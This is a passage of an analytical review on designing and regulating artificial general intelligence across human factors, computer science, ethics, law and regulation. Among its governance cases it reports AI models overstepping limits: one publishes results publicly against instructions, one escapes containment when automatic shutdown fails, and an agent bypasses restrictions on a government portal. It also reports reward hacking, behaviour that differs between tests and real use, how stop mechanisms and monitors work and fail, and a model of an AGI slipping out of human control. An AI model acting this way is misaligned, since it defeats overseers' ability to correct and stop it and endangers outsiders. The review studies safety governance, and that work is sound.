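# Designing and regulating artificial general intelligence across disciplines: human factors, computer science, ethics, law and regulation

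## The disciplines and the decisions they share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Computer scientists build the systems that come closest to it. But many decisions about those systems lie outside computer science, such as what a system is for, how much testing is enough, who may switch it off, and who pays for damage it causes. Many researchers therefore want human factors specialists, ethicists, lawyers and regulators to help design and regulate AGI, as ten human factors researchers urged in a joint statement in 2023. Whether they are right depends on what each profession can add to each decision.

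### Where the line falls, and how close AI is

Researchers share a rough idea of AGI but disagree about the test for it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compare AI systems with a well-educated adult, using the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. They turn the results into a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, credits this approach with drawing on a century of test-building, but finds it unsettled whether a system must act on its own or need only do well when prompted. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison with humans, arguing that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way.

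In September 2026, after OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society's own comparison shows how much a score can depend on how the model is tested. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, the same model scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A law that attached duties to "AGI" without saying how to measure it would invite disputes over such differences in scores.

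AI is much further along than older writing on the subject assumes. VentureBeat reported in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that, within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for 167 years, along with other results in mathematics and physics. People still set the agenda, supplied the first strategies and had to interpret the results. In *What is critical for human-centered AI at work?* (2023), Mazarakis, Bernhard-Skala and colleagues expected important parts of "innovation work", where neither the goal nor the path is known in advance, to stay with humans. Three years later, that boundary looks much less secure. Texts that put AGI decades away therefore have an outdated timetable, but their findings about how people work with machines go out of date more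 slowly, because human attention and memory have not changed.

### People as part of the system

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) studies how people interact with the rest of a system, and designs the system for safety, performance and wellbeing. *What is Ergonomics?*, an Australian introduction, describes its three branches and their usual topics. Physical ergonomics covers posture, repetitive movement and workplace layout. Cognitive ergonomics covers perception, memory and reasoning, and therefore mental workload and decision making. Organisational ergonomics covers structures, policies and processes.

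Monitoring alerts about AI systems on a night shift raises physical, cognitive and organisational questions. The desk and the lighting are physical. Whether the person watching the screen can tell a real alert from a false one at four in the morning is cognitive. Whether the rules allow that person to act on an alert without waking a manager is organisational, and a better screen will not change those rules.

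HFE specialists would call the whole arrangement a sociotechnical system, in which results come from how people, organisations, rules and technology interact. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to the 1950s and the Tavistock Institute in London, where Eric Trist and Fred Emery studied skill, teamwork and productivity in coal mines. The paper also describes three ages of safety research. Until the Second World War, engineers relied on technical devices such as safety valves and machine guards. Later, analysts added human factors to their calculations of risk. From the 1990s, after accidents such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, researchers turned to how whole organisations manage safety.

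A risk control is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a software limit, a training course or a law. AI developers tend to write mostly about software controls. A report on safeguards from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, covers measures in the model and the system around it, but explicitly excludes organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. That scope is legitimate, but it omits most of what the third age of safety research was about.

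Human oversight is an arrangement in which people monitor an AI system and can understand, correct or stop it. It is one of many risk controls, though it draws most of the attention. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, describes degrees of oversight ranging from a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, to a human "on the loop", who watches and steps in when needed.

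The disciplines also combine in different ways. In multidisciplinary work each one contributes its own part, while in interdisciplinary work they build one joint method or product. Mazarakis and colleagues do both in a single article. They first present the views of HFE, psychology, human-computer interaction, information science and adult education on AI in the workplace separately, and then try to merge the five views into one theory. Merging them is much harder because the contributors have to agree on terms.

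### From goals to withdrawal

The makers of an advanced AI system take roughly seven steps: they choose its goals, train it, evaluate it, add safeguards, release it, monitor it and eventually withdraw it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Other developers may divide the work differently. Most of the examples come from OpenAI because it has published detailed accounts of its decisions and failures.

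Executives, product managers and paying clients usually choose the goals. Business clients rather than end users often dictate the requirements, according to studies that Xu reviews, and specialists in human-centred design often arrive after the critical technical decisions. An HFE specialist who was involved when the goals were chosen could still influence which tasks go to the machine and which stay with people. An ethicist would ask whether those who may be harmed are also those who stand to gain.

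Research managers usually decide whether a training run should continue, and the decision is not purely technical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which is an evidence-backed written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Safety engineers and HFE specialists from those industries have long experience of such arguments, and regulators there have experience of reading them.

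Technical staff also choose the evaluations and the pass marks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the evaluations failed. During limited internal use, a model that could work alone for very long periods behaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught. Staff paused access, wrote new tests from the incidents, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The old tests and safeguards suited single actions, but the trouble lay in long sequences of steps that each looked acceptable. The HFE practice of studying decisions in real working conditions helps with this problem. HFE researchers work this way because people behave differently under test than at work, and the same is evidently true of some AI systems.

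Safety and security engineers choose the safeguards, but the choice is also a budget decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power it watches over. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* called that a severe tax on research efficiency. Engineering alone cannot determine how much safety would justify giving up that much computing power.

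The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who makes decisions about release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several functions, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. All three bodies are inside the company, and outsiders mostly become involved afterwards, through the law. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

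Once a system is running, automated monitors, staff and users all watch it. In the safeguards that OpenAI added for its long-running model, the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm looks false. The decision therefore rests with someone who may well want the task finished, and much of cognitive ergonomics applies to such a person. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often, a trade-off between needless alarms and missed problems.

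Withdrawal can mean pausing, restricting or retiring a model, and company leaders usually order it. After an incident in September 2026, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the model involved. Withdrawing a research model mostly affects its developer, but when a public product is withdrawn, people and firms that have organised their work around it are also affected, and contract lawyers and organisational ergonomists then have as much to contribute as engineers.

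### What each discipline brings

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) argues that humans should keep final authority. Xu's 2025 chapter bases its framework on the perspectives of technology, human factors and ethics. Law and regulation are not separate perspectives in that framework, although accountability is a guiding principle. A fuller list needs both, since law assigns duties and liability, and regulators check whether anyone meets those duties. The right-hand column of the table is a judgement, and the literature supports the first three rows better than the last two.

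| Discipline | What it contributes | What its practitioners tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | The system itself, its tests, monitors and technical limits | Governance, staffing and safety culture, which the Frontier Model Forum's report leaves out |
| HFE | Tasks, alarms and working arrangements that people can cope with | Methods for systems that learn and behave unpredictably, a gap that Xu notes |
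| Ethics | Reasons for accepting or refusing a risk, and attention to who bears it | How principles fare against cost and productivity goals, a problem that Mazarakis and colleagues raise |
| Law | Authority, duties, liability and remedies | Whether a real person can carry out the duty in the time available |
| Regulation | Outside checks, minimum standards and sanctions | Practice that differs from the documents a company submits |

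### Stopping a system in the middle of a task

Stopping an AI system while it is working involves all five disciplines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) defines loss of control as the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, so being able to stop a model is a large part of controlling it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

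Engineers have already built such a stop. OpenAI's *Control Room*, also of November 2026, describes a system that tracks the computing jobs in which research models run. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the system stops a job. A monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a layer that stores recent permissions for speed, and OpenAI wants to remove it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests by default. The system covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the public service has separate arrangements.

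A stop of this kind ends a model's output but does not undo what the model has already done. During one internal test, the long-running model was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it published them on GitHub, a public site. Staff closed the entry quickly, but OpenAI notes that other contest participants had already read it. Several later record entries cite it. That leak did no great harm, but a dangerous one would also be read before staff closed it.

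A shutdown that needs a human order depends on a person noticing the problem in time. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in the September 2026 incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and it took staff about two and a half more hours to halt the run manually. Compared with that delay, 35 seconds is very short. Part of the problem was a technical fault of a kind that Control Room may prevent, but a person had also seen the alert. An HFE investigator would want to know what the screen showed after the acknowledgement, because someone who believes that an automatic stop has worked has no reason to order another. Xu lists such problems among the effects of autonomous systems on their operators, including reduced situation awareness,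 meaning a weaker grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

OpenAI had already announced a rule in August that addresses the human part. *Pacing model development* requires staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Staff who are unsure must now stop, whereas before they could keep waiting. The September run lasted five times the 30-minute limit after the acknowledgement, so the existence of a rule is weak evidence that people will manage to follow it.

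The best argument for stopping a system on mere suspicion would be about who is harmed by a mistake, which I think is an ethicist's argument rather than an engineer's.

Stopping a system needlessly wastes the developer's computing time, but failing to stop it when necessary may harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Mazarakis and colleagues cite a related principle from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that users should have enough time to react and to veto when a system may be malfunctioning. The argument for stopping is strong for a research run but weaker when the stop itself can hurt someone. Halting a system halfway through transferring patients between hospitals might do more damage than letting it run. Engineers would then have to address the ethical problem by designing points at which the task can safely stop.

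At OpenAI, who may stop or resume work depends on the setting. An automated monitor can pause a job, staff must pause one under the 30-minute rule, a user can let a paused session continue, and leadership decides about whole programmes. A lawyer would want this chain of authority written down in advance, along with what happens to someone who stops a job in good faith but turns out to be wrong. Some of the commitments, such as OpenAI's policy of halting development at the highest level of risk, are voluntary (Fortune, 2026), although the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to adopt a policy of this kind. Under SB 53, a violation could bring fines in the millions of dollars. These rules still leave open who is liable to outsiders for damage done between an alert and a stop.

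The easiest way for a regulator to check this is to read the company's policy, and legislators increasingly build such policies into reporting duties. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Such scores can expose a vague or missing commitment, but they cannot show that a stop works at night with a tired person on duty. To check that, an inspector would need an unannounced drill and records of when the alert, the acknowledgement, the halt order and the last output occurred. The 35-second figure covers only the interval between the halt order and the last output.

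Inspectors would also need to hear about failures promptly. TechSpot reported that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patient records. It has since backed Californian bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. Such auditors could run the drill if their team includes someone who knows how to watch the operator as well as the software.

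## The argument for designing AGI with several disciplines

Societies mostly control dangerous behaviour with measures that work on people, such as fines and prison, which deter those who fear them, and professional codes, which bind those who care what their colleagues think. In *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Salmon, Hancock and Carden (2019) argued that such controls will not be enough for AGI, which could cause harm without having consciousness, emotions or moral values. They wanted researchers to start developing new controls immediately, and complained that too few disciplines were involved.

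They also described what HFE could contribute. An analyst maps a system's existing controls, models how an AGI would probably behave under them, and identifies harms the controls would not prevent. The analyst then designs new controls and reruns the model to check whether they prevent those harms. In 2019 the AGI being modelled was hypothetical, which has since caused considerable problems for the argument.

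### Where a control can act

Salmon and colleagues sorted AGI controls into three classes. The first acts on designers and developers so that they build safe systems. The second is inside the AGI and includes morals, decision rules and operating procedures. The third is in the system around the AGI and includes regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* describes a three-year project to design and test controls in all three classes.

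The case for several disciplines follows from this scheme. Computer scientists can write decision rules into a system, but lawyers and managers have to get a company to respect those rules under commercial pressure. For example, a programmer could perfect OpenAI's software for halting a model without making the company's 30-minute rule easier for staff to follow.

*Controlling AGI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to every element of a sociotechnical system, treating each as a possible place for a control. Its model is road safety, where driver training, road rules, licensing, road design and vehicle standards back each other up because any one of them can fail. A reader replied that the post boiled down to "Someone will have to do something". The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the three classes, which help a designer find places for controls but do not help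 much in choosing between controls or deciding who should build them.

### A small body of research

Early supporters of the argument had little formal analysis to draw on. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) searched three databases for peer-reviewed journal articles on the subject and included 16 in their review. Eight were philosophical discussions. Five used models, such as fault trees, which show how small failures combine into a large one. Two assessed existing legal and risk management processes, and one was a survey of public perceptions.

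Only three of the 16 articles described what the AGI would do. This is a serious weakness because a hazard analysis, a structured search before a system operates for ways it could cause harm, requires a description of the system's tasks and goals. McLean and colleagues also found no articles on defence or healthcare, where a mistake could easily kill people.

The total is small partly because McLean and colleagues left out conference papers and preprints, although they acknowledge that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences. The review is therefore good evidence that journals had published very little on the subject by August 2020, but much weaker evidence of how much formal work existed.

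The review's list of risks has lasted better, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) includes it as one of the repository's risk frameworks. The list has six categories, which are loss of human control, unsafe goals, unsafe development, poor ethics, inadequate management and threats to humanity's existence. Technical work alone cannot remedy unsafe development, which includes the race to build the first AGI, or inadequate management, which covers the shortcomings of current law and risk management.

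Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, considered how each of 15 categories of HFE method might help to design Prometheus, a fictional AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. They concluded that all 15 could contribute, although some methods would need extending. The test was not demanding, since every category passed and the judges were HFE researchers themselves. It shows that HFE researchers can think of uses for their methods, but not whether those methods would find hazards that computer scientists miss. Members of the same group later began to address that question by modelling an AGI that manages road traffic and an AGI-based combat aircraft.

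### Ten researchers and three questions

*Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest statement of the HFE case. Its ten authors independently answered three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which HFE concepts matter most in developing and running it, and how HFE can help make it safe, ethical and usable. Each had a guideline of 500 words for all three answers. Salmon collected the answers and wrote the introduction and summary, and the authors allowed only minor corrections to the originals.

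| Researcher | Main risk | HFE ideas to apply | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baber | Alignment built on mistaken ideas about values | Mapping the values and priorities in a field of work | Judge consequences in context |
| Burns | AGI that learns human hatred and bias | Teamwork, situation awareness, division of tasks | Work with AI developers and publish in their journals |
| Carden | Diverging values, malicious use, hazards early in development | Models of how AI interacts with the rest of a system | Build HFE into AGI and the institutions around it |
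| Cooke | Misuse, as with any technology | Teamwork, and a broader view of which tasks to hand over | Develop narrow AI instead |
| Cummings | People believing that AGI is already here | Trust and biases of perception | Train people in both fields |
| Hancock | Shrinking human autonomy | Human-centred design, with little hope of success | Impose limits on autonomous systems |
| McLean | Conflicts between an AGI's several goals | Methods for analysing teams, risks and whole systems | Make HFE methods faster and more computational |
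| Read | Removal of humans, or lives without purpose | Sociotechnical theory | Bring the disciplines together in design |
| Salmon | Catastrophe from a system that does what its designers asked | The whole of HFE, from control rooms to laws | Embed HFE throughout development |
| Stanton | Familiar problems of automation on a larger scale | Ten principles of sociotechnical design | Change in small steps that can be reversed |

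Read makes the most direct case for a joint design process. She wants HFE specialists to take part, but calls it vital that people from computer science, ethics, law and regulation do so too. HFE methods can identify what may go wrong, she writes, but "recommendations are best developed with those who will implement them". This is a practical argument, since a lawyer who helps design a safeguard will know why it exists, and an engineer who helps draft a rule can point out early if nobody could follow it.

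Stanton reaches a similar position through principles that he, Guy Walker and Salmon published in 2015. New technology needs input from several disciplines, including HFE, and HFE should be involved early because design choices have unintended results. Users' needs change as they use a system, so the design should be flexible and allow for new capabilities. The tasks it leaves to people should be useful and meaningful. Designers should specify only what they must at the start, retain what they learned from earlier systems, and treat the design process itself as a system.

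Not all of this transfers easily to AGI. Specifying as little as possible makes sense when the people doing the work can be trusted to fill in the rest. Several of the ten fear that an AGI will find its own way to a loosely stated goal, and giving such a system a sparse specification could be hazardous.

Cummings doubts that meetings between specialists will be enough. She wants a group of researchers and practitioners who are equally skilled in AI and human-systems engineering, and she dismisses much talk of human-centred AI as performative and superficial. In 2023 she was worried about overtrust. Some Tesla drivers had climbed into the back seat while the car drove itself, although the manufacturer told them to be ready to take over. A person trained in both fields would understand why the software fails on an unusual road and why a driver stops expecting it to fail.

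### Disagreement among the ten

The summary of the 2023 paper reports a clear consensus that AGI could seriously threaten human health and wellbeing. But Cooke does not think AGI is possible, and says that even if it were, its risks would be no different from those of guns, planes or social media. The agreement is also less impressive because seven of the ten had already written about AGI risk together in one or other of the two 2021 papers. The other three were Burns, Cooke and Cummings, and two of them gave the answers least concerned with AGI itself.

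Cooke objects to the goal of building AGI. People and machines are intelligent in different ways, she argues, so copying human abilities is a waste of effort. Dogs can be excellent at finding drugs or at finding bombs, but not both, and she would build AI the same way, with each system doing one job reliably and people staying in charge. Her view that AGI is impossible has become harder to defend now that AI systems help to prove famous conjectures, but such progress doesn't affect her argument that AGI is the wrong goal. That argument has support among AI researchers. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a poll by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, in which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. If Cooke is right, developers should involve ethicists and HFE specialists before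 deciding to build AGI, while they can still question the goal.

Baber accepts the question but rejects the usual technical answer. In decision theory, a utility is a number that expresses how much someone values an outcome, and on this view an AGI is aligned when its actions and ours serve the same utility. The standard example of failure is Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that uses up the world's resources to make paper clips. One remedy is to specify human utilities more carefully. Baber expects this to start an arms race in which the AGI counters each new specification. Another is to let the AGI infer what people value by watching them, but this still assumes that human values are clear and consistent enough to express as quantities.

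He would rather have people and machines judge consequences case by case, through narrative and negotiation. His proposal is much less complete than his criticism, because he does not explain how a developer would train a system to do this. But if the criticism is right, a better formula will not solve the problem of values, and the people who must live with an AGI's decisions have to help settle those values.

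Hancock predicts that HFE will have a "laudable, logical, but little-felt influence". He argues that companies adopt human-centred design when it helps them make money and drop it as soon as it appears to threaten their returns. HFE has often worked through professional standards, which take years to write, while AGI developers move far faster. According to the paper's own abstract, there was little evidence at the time that HFE was influencing AGI development programmes. Hancock's objection is the most damaging for anyone who hopes that inviting HFE specialists to join the design team will be enough, because managers can ignore their advice.

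Read is hopeful about the design process, but she expects many traditional HFE concepts to become redundant once AGI is mature. People probably won't be able to monitor such systems through screens that humans designed, and the AGI may design the interface itself. She therefore puts less weight on individual workload and usability than on how society and technology can adapt to each other. The older concepts are still useful for now, in cases such as OpenAI's failed shutdown of September 2026.

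### Bringing law and ethics inside the system

HFE researchers argued for including their own discipline, and in 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that AI safety also needed social scientists. Developers hoped to teach AI systems human values by asking people questions, and the answers would depend on how well people reason and how biased they are. Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played the part of the AI, so that researchers could study a training method before AI was capable enough to use it. More capable models have since removed much of the need for human stand-ins, but the proposal was more specific than much of the HFE literature about what work the added discipline would do.

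*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) proposes three uses of law in the design of AI systems. First, a system could follow the content of legal rules, so that an AI marketing a product would avoid fraudulent claims even where the law on fraud does not formally apply to it. Second, it could use methods of legal interpretation to deal with unclear instructions, much as a judge applies an old statute to a new case. Third, designers could borrow legal structures such as the law of agency, which limits what an employee may do for an employer and sometimes obliges the employee to ask before acting. This is a useful model for an AI agent working on someone's behalf.

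Their main reason is legitimacy. Companies write most of the rules that AI systems now follow, whereas laws in a democracy come from public processes that citizens can influence. They treat compliance with law as a lower bound, since plenty of lawful behaviour is still harmful, and insist that it cannot replace regulation of the companies themselves.

Before legal alignment could work, designers would have to decide which country's law applies when the developer, server, user and injured person are all in different places. They would also have to choose an approach to legal interpretation, on which judges themselves disagree. Some concepts, such as criminal intent, may not suit a machine at all. Engineers should settle these questions with lawyers, who could not turn the answers into software themselves. Because these decisions need both professions, legal alignment is a better argument for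 joint design than a general appeal for more disciplines.

*The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint*, a 2026 preprint, presents the morals of an AGI as limits that designers build into the system and its surroundings. It reinterprets well-known AI thought experiments as automation surprises, in which a machine does something its operators did not expect, and as mode errors, in which people act as if the machine were in a different state. It also proposes displays that would show operators how close a system is to behaving unsafely.

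For the wider structure, the preprint adapts the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's model of risk management, treating alignment as a problem of control through a hierarchy. In his 2023 answer, McLean expected future systems to look more like networks and thought that methods built on hierarchies might no longer be relevant. His doubt seems reasonable for large groups of AI agents that pass work to one another, but less so for the company that runs them, which still has managers and a board. The preprint's approach also leaves an ethical question that design cannot answer, because someone has to decide whose losses count in order to set the limits that engineers enforce.

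### What a wider panel wanted

The Millennium Project, an international network for research on the future, widened the range of experts it consulted on AGI. It first put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts. For the second phase, published as *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), it also recruited politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists, because it thought trusted global governance would require their participation.

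The second phase was a real-time Delphi, a survey in which participants can read each other's comments and revise their own answers until the survey closes. It ran from mid-November to the end of December 2023. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. They rated possible features of a United Nations agency that would certify national licensing of non-military AGI.

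Participants most clearly favoured being able to turn off an AGI, both manually and automatically, if it breaks its operating rules, and 70% rated this nine or ten out of ten. Requiring compliance with a possible UN convention came next, with 57% rating it that highly, while only 29% did so for continuous auditing through software embedded in every AGI. Opinion was much more divided on the overall form of governance. Between 41% and 51% of participants gave each of the five models a high rating for effectiveness, so there was no clear favourite.

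The question's wording limits what these figures can show, because it assumed there would be a UN agency and asked participants to rate its features. Some used the comments to say that they trusted competition more than public regulation. The project also recruited through its own network, so its results cannot be taken to represent lawyers or ethicists in general. Its planned next step was to use the answers from both phases to write scenarios for AGI governance, rather than to test any of the proposals.

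One participant's comment on the off switch was more useful than the percentages. The participant warned that turning off an AGI could itself be destructive, that someone might trigger the switch by mistake, and that an attacker could exploit it. The suggested remedy was to switch off separate modules instead of the whole system. Most of the panel also wanted businesses, academics, campaign groups and governments to take part in every element of governance. This would bring in a range of interests but not necessarily a range of skills, so a committee could include all these groups and still lack anyone able to tell whether the modules would shut down safely.

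### Whether AGI is a sound basis for rules

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. According to the university's account, he argues that nobody agrees on what AGI is, that AI always pursues goals people give it, and that programmers can correct a system when it goes wrong. He says even a very capable AI would need robots, power and infrastructure to escape human control. He would leave regulation to those who know each use of AI, with copyright law covering data scraping and the Food and Drug Administration overseeing medical AI.

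The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) adds that talk of AGI attributes human desires and motives to machines, draws attention away from present harms, and encourages overregulation and central control of the digital economy. Some AGI safety writing invites the first criticism. For example, the Sunshine Coast project expects AGI systems to have their own "thoughts, worries, feelings". But its proposed controls do not depend on that expectation, and Salmon, Hancock and Carden had already argued that a machine could do harm without any feelings.

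Mueller and the HFE researchers largely agree on the facts, as his own example shows. An AI playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles because this scored more points than finishing the race. Mueller sees a fault in the reward that a programmer can fix, while the HFE researchers see a small case of the danger they describe, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. They differ over whether people will notice and correct the fault in time. The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 partly support both sides. Staff regained control, as Mueller would predict, but only after the first safeguards had failed. His confidence in reprogramming seems too great for systems that work alone for long periods.

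The complaint about definitions is stronger. McLean and colleagues themselves found that the literature used terms confusingly and gave too little detail about what the supposed systems would do. The definition is still far from settled. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) disputes a *Nature* commentary declaring that AGI had arrived, and traces that claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Alan Turing. Regulators cannot wait for philosophers to agree on a theory of mind. *The wicked nature of AGI* (2025) treats the lack of a definitive formulation as one of the features that make AGI governance a "wicked problem", a planners' term for a problem that is hard to define once and solve.

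Lawmakers can avoid much of the difficulty of defining AGI by leaving the term out. Kolt and colleagues point to California's SB 53 and a similar New York law, which refer to conduct by AI models that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. A court can apply such a list without deciding whether the model is generally intelligent. Rules for each sector are useful too, but a medical regulator sees a general-purpose model only when someone uses it in medicine, after the developer has decided on its training and safeguards.

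Mueller disagrees with the HFE researchers about what to regulate, but he agrees that computer scientists should not decide it alone. He says that they are often poor judges of the social and political effects of technology, and his sector rules would give doctors, copyright lawyers and drug regulators more influence over AI.

### A seat, a consultation or an outside review

A discipline can be relevant to AGI design without needing a specialist on the design team. Judges' decisions are relevant to every commercial contract, but the parties negotiate without a judge present. A developer could instead consult specialists when a question comes up, or submit the finished design to outside reviewers. McLean and colleagues found both kinds of measure among the controls proposed in the 16 articles they reviewed, including consultation with a wider range of experts and review boards for risky research.

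The case for including HFE specialists in the design team is strongest for decisions that are hard to reverse. A reviewer who examines a finished AGI can report that its off switch is dangerous, but dividing the system into modules that stop separately may mean rebuilding it. The decision about which tasks people will keep is also hard to reverse, because a company that has removed its operators cannot easily restore their skills. The specialists may not need to stay on the team once developers have made these decisions.

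Consultation depends on the team knowing when to ask for help, and Salmon and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that it will. Salmon suspects that people in AI safety do not fully understand what HFE specialists do, and Burns expects developers to find their own answers rather than seek help. An engineer who sees an operator's slow reaction as carelessness will not think of calling someone who studies alarms. One solution is to give each discipline a permanent place on the team. Another is to include one of the dual-trained people whom Cummings wants, who could recognise the problem and call in a specialist. This would cost much less than having every discipline at every meeting.

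Outside review is better when the reviewer must be free to reject the design. Members of a design team share its deadlines and often its hopes for the product, and Hancock's argument about profit applies to them too. Regulators should not join the team as ordinary members, because they would later have to judge their own work. They can explain their requirements early and still make their decision separately. The Millennium Project recommends licences based on independent audits and unscheduled inspections by authorised third parties, and both depend on auditors and inspectors who took no part in the design.

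Read's list of professions therefore covers several jobs. Lawyers who work on legal alignment need to work alongside the engineers, while the company's advisers on liability can usually wait until they are asked. An ethicist on the team can notice that a design shifts risk onto outsiders, but neither the ethicist nor the company has the authority to accept that risk for them.

Nobody in this debate has yet measured how much difference it makes to include specialists from other disciplines in the design team. The 2023 paper collects the opinions of people whose own discipline would gain from the change, and none of the articles in the 2021 review compared a mixed design team with one that only took advice. A useful comparison would follow similar projects under each arrangement and record which hazards the specialists found, when they found them, and whether anyone changed the design as a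 result. Until someone does that, the argument supports early access to the design, with some power to change it, better than permanent membership of the team.

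## Models of AGI systems that do not yet exist

A hazard analysis starts from a description of the system, but nobody has built an AGI to describe. HFE researchers therefore invent one in enough detail to analyse. They call the result an envisioned world, a method that designers of space missions also use. In 2023 McLean and colleagues, members of the group behind much of the HFE argument, envisioned an AGI called MILTON that runs the roads of one Australian state. Many of the same researchers did the same for a combat aircraft, and safety engineers have since applied related methods to AI systems much closer to those in use today.

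### Inventing a traffic manager

MILTON (the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network) is a government-owned system that begins operating around 2050, a date that matched forecasts of AGI when the researchers were writing. It controls driverless cars, electronic signs and surveillance systems on roads that human drivers also use. Its stated goals are safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

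The researchers developed this world in three online workshops. They used the first to discuss which road transport jobs an AGI could take over, and the other two to draw an abstraction hierarchy, a map that connects a system's purposes to the functions and equipment that serve them. They considered MILTON's legal and ethical requirements, including privacy and fairness, and borrowed from an existing model of who controls what on Australian roads.

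Six of the eight authors then met for two days and turned the map into three networks, using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) method. The task network shows which tasks depend on each other. The social network shows which agents (people, organisations or machines) communicate with each other. The information network shows what information the agents need and how the pieces relate. MILTON's networks had five broad tasks, 33 agents and 41 pieces of information. The other two authors reviewed the networks, and the group revised them until everyone agreed.

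Density measures how tightly a network hangs together, as the share of possible links that actually exist. Where links have a direction, each of n nodes can send one to each of the n − 1 others, so:

density = edges / n(n − 1)

MILTON's five tasks are operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI and managing public relations. The researchers drew 15 of the 20 possible directed links between these tasks, a density of 0.75. They inferred that a badly performed task would soon affect the others. That is plausible, but broad tasks nearly always overlap, and a network of MILTON's 37 sub-tasks would probably have been much less dense.

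### Breaking one link

The researchers next applied EAST's "broken links" extension, which Stanton and Harvey published in 2017. Four of them listed the information that should pass along each link between tasks and between agents. For each item, one analyst then wrote down what would go wrong if it failed to arrive. A second analyst checked the results before the remaining authors reviewed them.

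One link runs from MILTON to its human controllers and should carry, among other things, MILTON's plans, so that the controllers can compare them with what they programmed it to do. The analyst removes the plans and leaves everything else in place. MILTON still manages traffic and the controllers can still see the roads, but they no longer know what MILTON will do next and cannot correct it before it acts. The analyst records that the controllers can't maintain an appropriate level of control, and classifies the risk as MILTON removing itself from human control.

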